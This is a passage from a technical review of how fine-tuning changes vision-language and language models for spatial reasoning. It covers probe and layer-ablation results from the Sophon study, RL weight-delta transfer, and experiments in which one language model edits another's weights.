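In the text-only run, the model received a written description of the board instead of a picture. The image encoder had nothing to process, so it received no gradient to change its weights. The run still produced 25.2 of the 27.7 points gained on the blocks (91%) and about half of the gain in geometry. A model can therefore get most of the improvement on the blocks without changing its image encoder, although the run with pictures may have changed the encoder anyway.

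Training on mathematics problems also improved performance on the blocks. MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained on such problems from the same starting point, reached 79.3%. Part of what Snake changed may therefore be common to many kinds of reasoning training. Xie and colleagues did find some differences between games. Training on a second game, in which the model had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees, helped more with questions about angles and lengths, while Snake helped more with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions.

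No published study seems to have traced weight changes from two-dimensional games to three-dimensional tasks. Momentè and colleagues compared the weight deltas of game-trained models, but their games were verbal. Other studies of spatial training report accuracy rather than weight changes. In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about objects hidden from view in sets of photographs. They trained a small model to draw a flat map of the scene before reasoning about it, then trained it further with RL. Together, the two steps raised accuracy from 37.8% to 61.3%. *Spatial-DISE* (2025) found that some kinds of three-dimensional training helped broadly with two-dimensional puzzles, while others helped little or did harm.

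### A test made of coloured points

The most detailed search for the weights behind a spatial skill uses flat images. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, wrote a program that draws blue and red points on a grey background with grid lines. Both colours form the same pattern, but the program shifts, rescales or rotates one of them. The points lie along a line, on a grid with x and y axes (Cartesian coordinates), or on a circular grid that gives distance and angle from a centre (polar coordinates).

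A typical question is whether the red points should move left or right to line up with the blue ones. Other questions are whether the two sets are aligned, which of two pictures shows the better alignment, and how large the rotation is. The pictures contain no objects, so a model cannot use knowledge such as that cups usually stand on tables.

Thirty untrained people scored 84–94% on seven of the eight kinds of question with fixed answers, and three leading commercial models averaged 77–83%. Gazak and colleagues focused on four open models with about seven or eight billion weights: LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics3. All four scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL gets 88.8% on BLINK, a test of spatial relations in photographs, but it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotated points.

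#### The answer was already readable

Gazak and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations. In the image encoders, probes identified the direction of the change with 83–85% accuracy. Accuracy was 97–100% for shifts and changes of size, but only 57–78% for rotations. In the language models, probes at the position where the model gives its answer could tell left from right with 80–86% accuracy, even in the last layer, although the models' own answers were no better than guesses.

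They also gave LLaVA-NeXT the points' coordinates as text. For points along a line, its accuracy rose from 47% to 89% in judging whether the two sets were aligned, and from 41% to 85% in judging the direction. So the language model can compare two sets of positions, although comparing written numbers may be a different computation from comparing points in an image.

Another of their observations is weaker evidence. When a model answered wrongly, the right word was typically its second choice out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. But these questions offered only two answers, so a model guessing between them would show the same pattern.

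Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models have the spatial information but do not route it to the answer. If they are right, training should be able to fix the problem without changing the image encoder's weights.

### Training one part at a time

They tested this by adding LoRAs of rank 32 to different parts of each model and training on 1,000 examples. They divided the language model into the last five layers, which they call the reader, and all the layers before them, which they call the workspace. These are the results for the three models whose starting accuracy they report for the same test:

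| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL | Idefics3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| Projector | 49.1% | 43.0% | 51.9% |
| Last layers of both encoder and language model | 47.6% | 56.2% | – |
| All language layers except the last five | 82.5% | 70.8% | 86.1% |

LLaVA-NeXT reached 84.2% when they trained the same part. To compare the parts, they calculated what share of the improvement from training the whole language model each one recovers:

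share = (accuracy with the part trained − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all language layers trained − accuracy before).

Training everything before the last five layers recovered 96–102%, while training only the last five recovered between −3% and 17%. A negative share means the model got worse.

The 96–102% range can only describe three of the four models. Training the whole language model brought the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, to 64.6%, a gain of 8.1 points, while leaving the last five layers untrained gave a gain of 14.3 points, about 177% of that. Training the last layers as well evidently hurt this model. Fine-tuning also made Qwen's answers about vertical shifts worse, so Qwen is the least typical of the four.

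### Two misleading maps

A researcher who had only the activations or only the weight delta of a trained model would have drawn the wrong map.

To follow the answer through the layers, Gazak and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the activation after each layer by the model's final output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every word, and the gap between the scores for the right direction and its opposite shows how far the model has progressed toward an answer. Before training, the right word scored higher only about half the time at every layer. After training, a clear gap appeared, but only near the end of the network. In three of the models, the right word then scored higher in 92–98% of cases.

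The gap appears in the last layers, but it comes from changes to the earlier ones. When Gazak and colleagues trained only the earlier layers, the gap appeared at full strength in the last five, whose weights had not changed. Training only the last layers produced no gap.

An invented model with two numbers in its activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the earlier layers pass on (p, q), where p is 1 if the points should move right and −1 if they should move left, and q is always 0. The last layers add 5q to the score of "right" and subtract 5q from the score of "left". A probe can read the answer from p, but both words get the same score, so the model guesses. Fine-tuning then changes an earlier weight so that q equals p:

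| Correct answer | Activation before | "Right" minus "left" before | Activation after | "Right" minus "left" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 10 |
| Left | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | −10 |

The scores differ in the last layers, although only an earlier weight changed. The probe does no better than before, because it could already decode p.

In this example, one could also repair the model by changing the last layers to read p. This failed in the real models, which is a little surprising because probes could read left and right from the activations there. Perhaps the useful signal is too weak, or varies too much from question to question, for the last five layers to use. But those layers also had far fewer adapter parameters than the rest, and all the adapters had the same rank and scaling. In earlier experiments with small random sets of weights, success depended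 on raising the learning rate. The last layers might therefore be able to learn the task under different settings.

#### Removing parts of an adapter

The weight delta misleads in a different way. Gazak and colleagues also trained adapters in the image encoder and the language model together, and then set the adapter to zero in one part at a time. This restores the original weights there and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned model alone:

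| Part of the adapter removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entire image encoder | Changes by at most 1.3 points |
| Last five language layers | Changes by at most 1.4 points, slightly upwards in two models |
| All earlier language layers | Falls by 18–36 points, to 52–55% |

Training changed weights in all three parts, but only the earlier language layers passed the necessity test. A list of the changed weights would therefore include the entire image encoder, which the new behaviour does not need. This agrees with *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025), which reports better average results when the image encoder stayed frozen during RL.

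A software fault could have produced the same result. Gazak and colleagues noticed that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, skips the parts of an adapter that belong to the image encoder without warning. They avoided this by adding each adapter to the model's weights before testing. Otherwise, the changes to the image encoder would have seemed useless even if they helped.

The changes to the image encoder and the last layers were removed separately, so these two parts may be able to compensate for each other, like groups A and B in the Roman numeral example. If so, their role is still small, because together they could not keep any model above its starting level once the earlier language layers were restored to their original weights.

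### How precise is the location?

The earlier language layers make up most of the language model. They are the first 23 of 28 layers in two of the models and the first 27 of 32 in the others, so they are a much larger part of the model than the last five layers. The image encoder is a better control for size because it has 24 to 32 layers, though with smaller matrices. Training it alone left three models at their starting level and raised the fourth by six points.

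Some of the activation evidence points more narrowly to the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, the words of the question draw most strongly on the image in layers 13 to 16, counting from zero. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) also found that, in another vision-language model, a small group of attention heads in the middle layers activates the spatial features. Neither finding shows that the weights there had to change, because a head can pass on a signal that comes from changed weights elsewhere, as with the instruction-following heads that Sun and colleagues studied.

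*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) divides the language layers into equal thirds and compares models before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after RL. Freezing the middle or last third during RL removed most of the benefit, while freezing the first third did much less harm. Copying layers from the RL model into the supervised one also transferred some of the improvement, mainly in reasoning and in connecting that reasoning to the picture.

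The last five layers were unimportant here, which may be compatible with the finding in *Sophon* that the last third was necessary. In a model with 28 layers, the last third is about nine layers, and four of them belong to the part that Gazak and colleagues found sufficient. The changes needed in both studies could lie in the middle layers and those four. The tasks also differ, because the RL models had to write out long solutions to mathematics problems instead of choosing a direction.

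Whole layers may be too coarse a unit in any case. *FRISM* (2026) argues that a single layer can keep vision and reasoning in separate sets of directions. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, provide a test with a proper random control. They took the weight delta of a language model that had learned mathematics through RL on text and added it to the language layers of a vision-language model. In one version, they kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix and enlarged it until the change had its original overall size. These are the scores on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures:

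| What they transferred | MathVista |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| The whole delta | 76.7% |
| Strongest direction in each matrix | 81.0% |
| Random directions (average of ten draws) | 74.1% |
| Weakest directions | 73.1% |

The strongest directions worked better than random ones of the same size, and better than the whole delta, so the direction of the change mattered here as well as the layer. The advantage over the whole delta was smaller in the other two model families tested, and three of the fifteen comparisons showed a small loss. The donor's training at this stage included no pictures, so the result also supports the idea that some gains in visual mathematics come from better reasoning rather than better visual perception.

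### How far the repair reaches

The repaired models in *Sophon* did not learn spatial comparison in general. Gazak and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on only one coordinate system and tested it on all three:

| Tested on | No training | Trained on all three | Trained on Cartesian only | Trained on polar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | 55.4% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 77.6% |
| Line | 45.0% | 79.5% | 66.2% | 72.8% |
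| Polar | 50.8% | 62.0% | 51.7% | 67.3% |

Training on polar pictures helped with Cartesian ones much more than the reverse. On polar questions about direction, the model trained on Cartesian pictures dropped from 51% to 26%, because it answered with words such as "left" when the choice was between "inward" and "outward". Cartesian training helped with polar pictures only in the two LLaVA models, by 8.5 and 13.1 points.

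Training did not improve accuracy on the direction of rotation. After training on 1,000 rotation examples alone, Qwen2.5-VL could tell clockwise from counterclockwise in 51% of cases, and its accuracy on Cartesian shifts had fallen from 47% to 30.5%. Models trained on the full mixture could detect with 100% accuracy whether a rotated set was out of line, but could not tell which way it had turned. The probes on the image encoders also did worst on rotation, so there may be less information to route. The leading commercial models also score about 50% on telling clockwise from counterclockwise.

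The trained models still performed well with different markers, backgrounds and picture sizes. But their scores fell by 11–30 points with new colours, and three of the four models lost 17–26 points when red and blue were swapped. They had partly learned which colour to move, a cue unrelated to geometry.

The small number of training runs also limits these results. For the transfer between coordinate systems, Gazak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL and two of each LLaVA model, and the experiments with more than 1,000 examples used a single run. After training, all the models except LLaVA-NeXT kept their scores on two other spatial tests. LLaVA-NeXT lost about 7 points on BLINK and gained 6–9 on the other test. Gazak and colleagues did not test non-spatial abilities, so it is mostly unknown whether the changed layers are specific to spatial reasoning.

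### Does repaired routing count as a new skill?

Gazak and colleagues say that the open models already had the ability and that fine-tuning only connected it to the answer. This resembles the wrapper account, in which fine-tuning adds a small change around an old skill. The readable activations and the text-only test support their claim, as does the image encoder, where probe accuracy changed by less than one point after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. By Donoway and colleagues' criterion, the speed of learning also suggests that fine-tuning elicited an existing skill. Training on 500 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 54.7% to 78.7%, about 70% of the gain from 10,000.

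On the other hand, nobody got the open models to use this ability without changing their weights. When asked to describe the picture first, the models still scored 47–53%, and their descriptions named the right direction only 54–63% of the time. A probe can also read a pattern that the network has never used, such as the average position of the red points, and the network would then still have to learn to use it.

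The failed transfer is the best argument for calling this a new skill. If the models already had a general ability to compare positions and training had only connected it to their output, one would expect training on Cartesian pictures to help with polar ones. Instead, the models learned links between certain image features and certain words, and each coordinate system needed its own links. One could reply that "inward" is just another output of the same ability and needs its own connection.

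The distinction matters little for behaviour, because the model can now answer many questions that it could not answer before. It matters more for localisation, because the weight changes that the experiments locate only made the answer available to the last layers, as with a wrapper. The computations that extract positions from the picture mostly existed before fine-tuning, and some of them are in an encoder whose changes during fine-tuning made no difference.

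### Spatial edits written by a language model

If only a missing connection keeps a model from using a skill, someone might be able to write the necessary change by hand. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced weight-space programming, in which one language model directly edits another's weights. The editor follows an instruction in ordinary language and uses no gradient descent, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026). The best-known patch changed 131,072 weights (0.016%) of Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

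The patch changes one feed-forward matrix in each of two layers. It weakens a direction associated with repeating the same text. According to *Self-WSP* (2026), the editor, GPT-6, computed its most effective direction from the model's activations, so it did not find the place to edit from the weights alone.

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the patch on spatial problems in text and compared it with LoRA. One task gives an observer's position and heading and asks where a landmark is relative to the observer. For example, an observer at (2, 87) faces west, and the landmark is at (1, 62). The landmark is 1 unit west and 25 units south, so it is mainly to the observer's left. In the other task, StepGame, the model has to combine a chain of statements such as "T is north east of W". To look for side effects, they also asked the model which of two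 points on a map is closer to a third.

| Model | Weights changed or trained | Observer | StepGame | Map distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.0% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Original plus shuffled patch | 0.016% | 1.6% | 19.8% | – |
| Original plus patch | 0.016% | 22.1% | 33.7% | 94% |
| Patched, plus rank-one LoRA | 0.09% | 100% | 98.8% | 0–2% |

For the second row, Yang and colleagues shuffled the patch's entries within each matrix. The gain disappeared, so the arrangement of the changes matters. Compared with a random part, the patch clearly succeeds.

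On most of these tasks, however, the patch only let the model finish what it could already do, and it does not contain spatial reasoning. On the observer questions, the original model kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 126 or 127 of 128 cases, while the patched model did so in only three. The patched model's score of 22.1% on these questions is no better than the 25% it could get by always giving the same answer. Yang and colleagues also prevented the runaway answers without changing any weights, by turning off the model's separate thinking stage and asking it to reason in its visible answer. The original model then scored 96% on map distances, 29.7% on the observer task and 25.5% on StepGame. The patched model's better result on StepGame remains unexplained.

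The title of *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude as the editor, suggests that edits to different weights can repair the same fault.

#### A further edit and a random one

Yang and colleagues then tried to add real spatial ability to the patched model, in five experiments without gradient descent. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra could inspect the model's weights and activations and run it on a set of practice problems. It changed 85,519 weights in four matrices, 0.011% of the model, to strengthen a direction that distinguished early from late stages of failed attempts. These are the numbers of correct answers in runs with the same random seed:

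| Model | Observer (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 34 | 69 |
| Patched, plus the new edit | 31 | 65 |
| Patched, plus a random change of matching size | 26 | 67 |

The new edit did no better overall than the random change, and slightly worse than leaving the patched model alone. The other four attempts did not help either. In the last of these, Yang and colleagues looked for activations that an edit could strengthen. To solve the observer task, the model has to determine whether the horizontal or the vertical difference is larger, but a probe at the points where the model draws its conclusion identified the larger one with only 53.6% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. The points they examined apparently contained no signal for training to route, whereas the probes in *Sophon* had found one.

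#### What the LoRA learned

With the LoRA, the model avoided this problem because it had learned to write the comparison down. The training examples contained full solutions, including steps such as finding the two differences and stating which is larger, so the model could use its own text as input for the next step. When Yang and colleagues trained a larger LoRA on the answers alone, it reached only 23.7% on the observer task and 12.2% on StepGame. What a model can learn from a small update depends on how the examples present the solution, as Prasad and colleagues also found for school mathematics.

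They also trained an adapter on consistently wrong conclusions, for instance with every direction turned one step clockwise. It gave the corresponding wrong answers to all 128 observer questions and matched the altered labels on 197 of 200 StepGame questions. The adapter had therefore learned the content of the training solutions, not merely a habit of giving short answers.

The procedure generalized only partly. An adapter trained without some of StepGame's sentence patterns still solved 82% of the problems containing them, compared with 95% for one trained on all of them. On difficulty levels above those in training, accuracy was 42% instead of 93%. On combinations of heading and answer missing from the training data, two adapters scored 50% and 33%. One typical error was to write correctly that south is to the right when facing east, and then conclude that the landmark was behind the observer.

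The adapters also made the model write StepGame solutions to problems that did not call for them. On the map distances, where the patched model had scored 94%, the model with adapters gave answers such as "upper-right" when the choice was between B and C. The same happened when the question compared products by price and weight, with no mention of space. The skill of comparing distances may well have remained in the model, as in other cases of apparent forgetting, but Yang and colleagues did not try to recover it.

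The adapters were trained in all 24 layers of the model, so the results do not show which layers hold the new procedure. Setting the adapter to zero in one group of layers at a time, as Gazak and colleagues did, could identify them. It could also show whether the same part of the adapter solves StepGame and disrupts performance on the distance questions.
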